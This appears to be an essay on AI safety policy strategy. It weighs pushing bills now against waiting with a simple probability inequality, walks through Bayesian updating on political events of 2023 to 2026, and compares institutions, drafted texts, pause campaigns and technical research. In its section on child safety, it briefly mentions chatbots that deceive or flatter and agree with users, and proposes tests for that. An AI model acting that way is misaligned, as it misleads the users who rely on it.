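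Preferring Durland's comment just because of that would be outcome bias. The better reason to prefer it is that Durland asked for evidence that already existed. Downs's theory and the failed climate bill were both available, though Downs also gave Barnett some support by expecting part of the attention to last.

### When pushing now beats waiting

Suppose advocates must decide whether to push for a strict bill now or wait for the next policy window. Pushing could succeed, but it could also cause a backlash that hurts the next attempt. Let

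- *p* be the chance that the strict bill passes now
- *r* be the chance of another window in time for a law to matter
- *s* be the chance of success in that window if there has been no backlash
- *d* be the amount by which a backlash lowers *s*.

Waiting yields *r* × *s* successes on average, and pushing now yields *p* + *r* × (*s* − *d*). If a success is worth the same whenever it comes, pushing now is better when

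*p* > *r* × *d*.

Since *s* cancels out, two advocates can use this test even if they disagree about how the next attempt would go. With *p* = 0.15 and *r* = 0.8, pushing is better if *d* is below about 0.19, and waiting is better if *d* is above that. For example, if *d* is 0.1, *r* × *d* is 0.08, which is less than *p*, but if *d* is 0.25, *r* × *d* is 0.20, which is more than *p*.

This version slightly overstates the case for pushing, because it counts a law now and a law later as two successes when the first might make the second unnecessary. If only one success counts and *s* is 0.5, the answer changes at a *d* of about 0.13 instead.

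Nobody in 2023 knew *d*, although some people in AI safety worried that the year's warnings would look silly by 2028 if nothing terrible had happened. SB 1047 probably did not cause much of the later opposition. If a failed bill mainly leaves behind a text and a coalition, *d* is negative and pushing is always worthwhile.

People who expect dangerous AI soon should use a lower *r*, because there is less time for another window to open. If windows open at random, once every three years on average, the chance of at least one in the next *T* years is 1 − e^(−*T*/3).

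| Years until it is too late | *r* | *r* × *d* if *d* = 0.1 | *r* × *d* if *d* = 0.25 | Best choice if *p* = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.07 | Push |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.12 | Push |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Push if *d* = 0.1, wait if *d* = 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.24 | Push if *d* = 0.1, wait if *d* = 0.25 |

Timelines matter only if the backlash would be large. When *d* is smaller than *p*, pushing is better however much time is left, but when *d* is 0.25, it is better only if less than about two years and nine months remain.

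Published expectations in 2023 and 2024 fell on both sides of that line. In 2023, Geoffrey Hinton suggested that AI would surpass people in 5 to 20 years, which would favor waiting if *d* is 0.25. In 2024, Anthropic warned that serious misuse might be possible in as little as one to three years, which mostly favors pushing. Leicht allows the same exception to the case against pushing early.

Most people are unsure about timelines, though, and a modest chance of a short one doesn't change much. With *d* at 0.25, an advocate who thinks there are either two years left or ten would have to be about 76 percent sure of two before pushing became the better choice. Pushing hard on a short timeline that turns out to be wrong also damages the advocate's credibility, which makes *d* larger.

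The inequality leaves out the option of a milder bill. Suppose a milder bill has a 40 percent chance of passing, is worth half as much as the strict bill, and causes no backlash. It would add 0.20 to what waiting would yield, while the strict bill would add 0.07 if *d* is 0.1 and do harm if *d* is 0.25. These numbers are invented, but someone who compared only a strict bill with no bill could easily have missed the best choice.

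### Mistakes that were avoidable then

"It was reasonable at the time" can become an excuse for anything. An advocate can justify almost any push after the fact by claiming to have believed that time was short or that no backlash would follow. But the standard still condemns choices that ignored cheap evidence, and there are several candidates from 2023 and 2024:

- **Treating Biden's order as permanent.** After December 2023, any plan that needed the order to survive also needed a second plan for a Trump victory.
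- **Assuming that attention would last.** Durland asked for base rates within a week of Barnett's post. Looking up a few earlier surges of public concern would have taken an afternoon.
- **Putting perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal terms in the first draft of SB 1047.** A few conversations with critics before Wiener introduced the bill might have shown that they would cause trouble.
- **Letting officials believe that the chatbots of 2023 already made biological attacks easier.** Nobody had good evidence for this, even before RAND's test. Advocates could have said plainly that the danger lay in later models.

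Given what was known at the time, failing to predict Trump's victory wasn't a mistake, and neither was asking Newsom to sign SB 1047 when he would probably veto it. By September 2024 the bill's supporters had already taken most of the political damage from backing it, so even a 23 percent chance of his signature was worth pursuing.

Advocates could have caught one more mistake without any evidence. Anyone who believed in 2023 that AI had become a permanent political issue should have expected more chances to legislate, and so had less reason to hurry. The case for hurrying was strongest for those who thought the chance would soon pass. Barnett avoided this mistake, expecting lasting attention and recommending caution. Advocates who expected the attention to last but treated 2023 as the only chance were assuming both a high *r* and a low *r*, unless they also thought dangerous AI was very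 close.

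## What a well-calibrated update would have looked like

In 2023 nobody could know which of the three readings was right, but a strategist could give each one a probability and revise it after each new event. To revise them by Bayes' rule, the strategist would multiply each reading's probability by the chance of the event if that reading were true, then scale the results to add up to 100 percent. Even a dramatic event should leave the probabilities unchanged if it is equally likely under every reading.

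### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that a strategist initially assigns a 50 percent probability to a passing shock, 20 percent to a lasting shift and 30 percent to recurring shocks. The 2023 surge should barely move these figures, because attention jumps that year under all three. Anyone who inferred a lasting shift from the Bletchley summit was relying on an event that was just as likely under a passing shock.

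The federal reversal of 2025 carries some information. Say that its chance was 80 percent under a passing shock, 40 percent under a lasting shift and 60 percent under recurring shocks. Multiplying gives

0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18,

which add up to 0.66. Dividing each by 0.66 gives about 61, 12 and 27 percent. The table repeats the step for two later developments.

| | Passing shock | Lasting shift | Recurring shocks |
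|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of the federal reversal | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability after it | 61% | 12% | 27% |
| Chance of continued state lawmaking | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Probability after it | 32% | 25% | 43% |
| Chance of the renewed alarm of 2026 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Probability after it | 6% | 25% | 68% |

The reversal raises the probability of a passing shock by 11 points, and state lawmaking then lowers it by 29. The state laws got far less attention than the revocation of Biden's order, but on these numbers they were stronger evidence. That evidence was available by late 2025, before the new alarm.

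### Other starting points and overlapping evidence

The next table shows where the strategist ends up after changing some of the inputs.

| Change to the example | Passing shock | Lasting shift | Recurring shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 25% | 68% |
| Start with equal probabilities | 3% | 34% | 62% |
| Start at 80, 10 and 10 percent | 22% | 28% | 50% |
| Start at 20, 60 and 20 percent | 2% | 61% | 37% |
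| Ignore the federal reversal | 4% | 34% | 62% |
| Raise the chance of state lawmaking under a passing shock to 0.4 | 12% | 24% | 64% |
| Do that, and raise the chance of renewed alarm under a passing shock to 0.3 | 29% | 19% | 52% |

The probability of a passing shock falls in every row, even for someone who began 80 percent sure of it. It is much less clear which of the other two readings is right, because the three events together are only 1.8 times as likely under recurring shocks as under a lasting shift. A strategist who started out strongly favoring a lasting shift would still favor it.

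The last two rows correct for the example's multiplying the three chances as if the events were independent. They probably weren't, and counting overlapping evidence as if each piece were new leads to overconfidence. States may have legislated partly because Washington had withdrawn. If so, state activity after the reversal was more likely under a passing shock than the original 0.2. The 0.1 for renewed alarm may also be too low, since a model that can hack critical infrastructure would frighten even officials who had lost interest in AI governance. With both corrections, the chance of a passing shock is still 29 percent.

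### Why beliefs should not swing predictably

Suppose an advocate in 2024 knew that losing Biden's order would make them a pessimist. The order already had roughly even odds of being lost, so the advocate should have felt part of that pessimism beforehand. In the example, the reversal had a 66 percent chance of happening. It raises the probability of a passing shock to 61 percent, and its absence would have lowered it to 29 percent. The average, weighted by those chances, is

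0.66 × 61% + 0.34 × 29% ≈ 50%,

exactly the starting belief. This holds generally. A calibrated person may expect to change their mind, but can't expect to change it in a particular direction.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned this principle into a test that works even if nobody knows what the right beliefs were. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability. They measure uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50 percent and zero at certainty. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, movement equals the reduction in uncertainty on average.

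The paper's example is a person who watches two coin tosses and estimates the chance of two heads. The estimate starts at 25 percent, so uncertainty is 3/16. If the first coin lands heads, the estimate rises to 50 percent, then goes to either 100 or 0 after the second toss, for a total movement of 5/16. If the first coin lands tails, the estimate drops to 0, for a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

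In the AI example, the probability of a passing shock goes from 50 percent to 61, then 32, then 6. Total movement is about 0.16, close to the fall in uncertainty of about 0.19. A strategist might also start at 50 percent but drop to 10 after Bletchley, jump to 90 after the Paris summit and return to 10 in September 2026. Total movement would then be 1.44, while uncertainty would fall by only 0.16. The strategist would end up nearly as confident as in the first case, but with nine times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justifies.

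One such history is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the person reasoned badly, because events sometimes point one way and then the other. By Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound, someone who starts at 50 percent and updates correctly will move that much at most 17 percent of the time.

Excess movement is common even among people who volunteer to forecast. Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 forecasters, recruited largely through professional societies, research centers and alumni groups, who made nearly 600,000 estimates about 291 geopolitical events from 2011 to 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20 percent too much. The same people tended to overshoot in both halves of a year, which suggests that the excess came more from personal habit than from a run of confusing news.

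*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people also overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Its experiment gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths. They treated the weakest clues as about twice as strong as they were, and switched from overreacting to underreacting at clues that should move a 50 percent belief to about 64 percent. Prices in sports betting and stock options showed a similar pattern.

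On the illustrative numbers, the federal reversal falls close to that changeover, so people might have judged it about right. State lawmaking and the renewed alarm were stronger signals, which people tend to underrate. People are most likely to overrate small political news, such as the title of a summit. In September 2026, Gold reported momentum for a Senate bill, and six days later Everett and Gold reported a closing window. That change gave a funder planning for 2028 almost no useful information.

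### What strategists wrote in 2025 and 2026

Days after the Paris summit, Leicht wrote that events pointed to more than "a temporary setback". Trump had been elected three months earlier and had already revoked Biden's order, so the summit should have changed few minds. Leicht's plan was less pessimistic. A week later, *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch* discussed how the movement could position itself for a time when politicians cared more about AI safety, which makes sense only if their attention might return.

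A year later the mood was still poor. In February 2026, the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy published *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?*, an essay by a member of the Canadian government's AI strategy task force. Only four of the task force's 30 members focused on safety, and the essay describes the same emphasis on growth around the world. Anthropic announced Mythos about six weeks later.

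By July some people had forgotten the earlier surge. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) recalls telling someone from the national security world about nearly a decade of work on AI policy. The person laughed and said, "No one cared about AI until Mythos." Rinehart considers the remark fundamentally true, but Congress had heard from 131 AI witnesses in 2023. The essays are by different writers, so they can't show that any one person's beliefs moved too much. But a funder who followed the general mood would have changed direction twice.

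Forecasts with dates are easier to check. In January 2026, Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* predicted deadlock in Congress until the midterms, a brief policy window once the new members took office, and a return to campaigning as the presidential primaries approached in late 2027. Leicht also expected Alex Bores to lose his primary, simply because the field was crowded. Congress did deadlock, and Bores lost. But the forecast that "not much else will happen in policy until the midterms" missed the June executive order and the use of export controls against Anthropic.

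The window after the midterms is still to come. Two days after the election, Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that the Chamber of Progress was asking for such standards. The request fits the forecast, but the coalition gives up nothing by making it. Leicht also expects Trump to sign a compromise if Congress passes one, because a veto would hurt Vice President JD Vance's chances of becoming president. That prediction can be tested by the end of 2027.

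Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) kept their expectations steady while alarm was high. In *The Next Mythos Moments*, written the week the FRONTIER Act appeared in the House, they thought a major AI law was unlikely in 2026. With a few weeks left in the year, that forecast looks right.

### Building institutions first

Leicht wanted advocates to concentrate on AI safety institutes. These institutes face little opposition until governments give them controversial duties. Critics of the EU's AI Act, for example, blame the office that enforces it.

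The events of 2026 strengthened the case for government expertise. After Mythos, the White House's chief economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, suggested approving AI models the way the government approves drugs. The administration then chose a voluntary process, and within two weeks it was forcing models off the market. Leicht and Phillips-Robins attribute this to officials having no prepared response. They want the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to hire more people and learn to test open models, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. They warn that if civilian agencies aren't ready, intelligence agencies or the military may take over testing and do it in secret.

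Some preparations have to start years ahead. Software companies could use a few weeks of early access to Mythos to fix their code, but a government can't develop vaccines or stockpile protective equipment that fast. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes building government capacity ahead of time while avoiding overregulation in the short term. It rejects the idea that safer development must be slower.

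An institute with expertise but no authority still depends on companies' cooperation, and a new government can change its purpose, as happened in the United States in 2025.

### Working while governments are uninterested

Whittlestone made suggestions for a period when few politicians cared about AI safety. One was to make better arguments to officials and the public. Another was to find policies that reduce AI risk and also serve a goal the government already has. For example, AI tools for developing vaccines appeal to ministers who want growth, and tracking what AI models can do appeals to those who worry about national security. Any government has reason to plan for an AI-assisted attack on its power grid.

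This approach is attractive mainly because it can produce results in a bad year. The danger is that the other goals become a disguise for safety aims, which Leicht expected politicians to see through. Whittlestone answers that the overlap between safety and those goals must be genuine. That answer is honest, but it excludes the rules that matter most to safety strategists, such as a power to stop a model's release, which serves few other goals.

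Leicht later moved closer to this approach, recommending that frontier policy in the period after the midterms be tied to subjects voters already care about. A child-safety law could require tests for deception and sycophancy (a chatbot's tendency to flatter and agree with its user) instead of age checks. The same tests would be useful for frontier models. States have mostly kept child safety and frontier policy apart, so someone would have to connect them deliberately.

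### Texts for the next incident

Whittlestone's remaining suggestion was to draft rules in advance. The Senate talks of September 2026 show why, since nineteen days is too little time to write a good law from scratch.

But a text written in advance may address the wrong danger. Leicht points out in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a campaign built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or a threshold of 10^25 training operations, would have been basically unworkable by September 2025. Anyone with a draft ready therefore has to keep revising it.

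Politicians may also use only the parts they like. Leicht expects any law from the new Congress to come from "a sense of having to do something", and fears it could combine broad preemption with narrow rules on current harms. Leicht would therefore prepare a good version of each idea politicians are likely to favor, instead of one ideal frontier bill that negotiators could drop. A good text helps only if leaders schedule a vote, and in 2026 Congress passed none of the detailed bills it had on frontier models. Still, a few lawyers and researchers cost much less than a national campaign.

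### Pressing harder in public

Groups such as PauseAI draw the opposite lesson from the same defeats. The forum post *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* asks whether opponents would let any worthwhile policy pass if even SB 1047 provoked such resistance and failed. It concludes that policy work alone isn't enough. SB 53's passage weakens this argument, though a supporter could reply that the bill passed because it required so little.

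Leicht objects that a mass movement would probably not stay focused on safety. Arguments about loss of control attract few people, so organizers would have to recruit those who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of big technology companies, and these concerns could take over. Road safety campaigners can measure their progress by counting deaths, but no comparable number exists for the risk of losing control of AI. Leicht also fears that politicians would dismiss genuine public support as organized by wealthy funders.

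The pause movement is still small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a San Francisco protest small enough to fit in a couple of train cars. It also reports that someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in April 2026, and that police arrested a 20-year-old who had written online about existential risk. Opponents can use such a crime against people who had nothing to do with it. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports doubts that striking screenwriters, neighbors of data centers and AI researchers could ever agree on one aim.

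In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a moratorium on building data centers. Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose it. If only the United States paused, chips, money and talent would eventually gather in another country, possibly a less democratic one. An international treaty could prevent this, but politicians in a hurry would pass the domestic moratorium first and leave the treaty for later.

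The reply *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* objects that Leicht implicitly treats a pause as drawing a new future at random from a fixed set of possibilities. A pause that gave researchers time to make AI safer would change that set. One commenter adds that the bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Leicht had considered the export ban and thought supply chains would move around it over time.

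Leicht also expected moderates to reject the whole idea, and some did within hours of the bill's introduction, including Democratic senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman. That did not stop three other senators from negotiating a safety bill in September, so the damage to moderate proposals can't have been very large.

The midterms offer campaigners some encouragement. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. That is far above Cygnal's 1 percent, but the NBC question combined AI with data centers and did not ask voters for the main reason for their vote.

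### Moving effort to technical research

Technical safety research doesn't depend on Senate votes, and its results stay useful whoever is president. Some of it is also preparation for policy. Leicht and Phillips-Robins judge that neither the government nor outside evaluators can yet test models at scale before release, so a law requiring such tests would depend on methods and expertise that hardly exist.

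The drawback is that companies decide whether to use the results. A method that makes a model safer but delays its release may go unused if competitors don't use it either, and rules are the usual remedy. Effort is also hard to move back to policy, because a policy team takes years to build its contacts and reputation. A funder who closed one after Paris could not have restored it in time for Mythos.

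### Where the money and people went

Election spending provides the clearest figures on how organizations shifted. According to Gage, super PACs run by AI safety groups and populist critics of AI companies had spent $44.4 million on the midterms by 6 November 2026, compared with $27.9 million by super PACs favoring light regulation. Some advocates had evidently concluded that informing politicians was not enough. In October, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the industry's main network had received no new donations in the previous quarter.

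Staffing shows signs of a similar shift. Leicht noted in September 2025 that MATS, a program known for training AI safety researchers, had begun to direct young people into building a public movement. None of this shows how many people or grants moved from policy to technical research after Paris, because election spending comes from different budgets.

Leicht had described a field that depended on very few funders, mainly Open Philanthropy and for a time the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Its organizations were so alike that one group's failure hurt all of them. Leicht wanted some to be openly Republican, some to ally with unions, and others to do only neutral research, but admits that many groups can get money only from those few funders. The election money has only partly solved this, since much of it comes from Anthropic, and depending on an AI company creates a new problem for a safety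 group.

### Which proposals survive all three readings

| Proposal | Passing shock | Lasting shift | Recurring shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build institutions | Keeps some expertise in government | Gives later laws a competent regulator | Gives officials a response to the next alarm |
| Serve other policy goals too | One of the few things still possible | Slower than direct regulation | Useful between alarms |
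| Keep texts ready | Mostly wasted, but cheap | Useful whenever a committee takes up the subject | Most valuable here |
| Campaign for a pause | Has to work against fading interest | Could turn approval into votes | Strongest just after an alarm, when hasty laws are also likeliest |
| Do technical research | Continues without political support | Supplies tests for regulators | Continues between alarms |

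Institutions, technical research and a small drafting team are worth having in every scenario. The value of a campaign for a pause depends more on circumstances. Leicht describes raising public attention as a way of increasing volatility, which could make policy much better or much worse. Someone who thinks the default path leads to disaster has good reason to want more volatility, while someone who thinks things are going fairly well does not. Counting bills or hearings won't settle that disagreement, because it is about how dangerous AI is.

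In the worked example, the combined probability of a lasting shift and recurring shocks never falls below 39 percent, even just after the reversal. A funder willing to pay for a drafting team given at least a one-in-four chance of using it would therefore have kept the team throughout. The same funder could still have moved money in 2025, for instance from work on Congress to work on the states.
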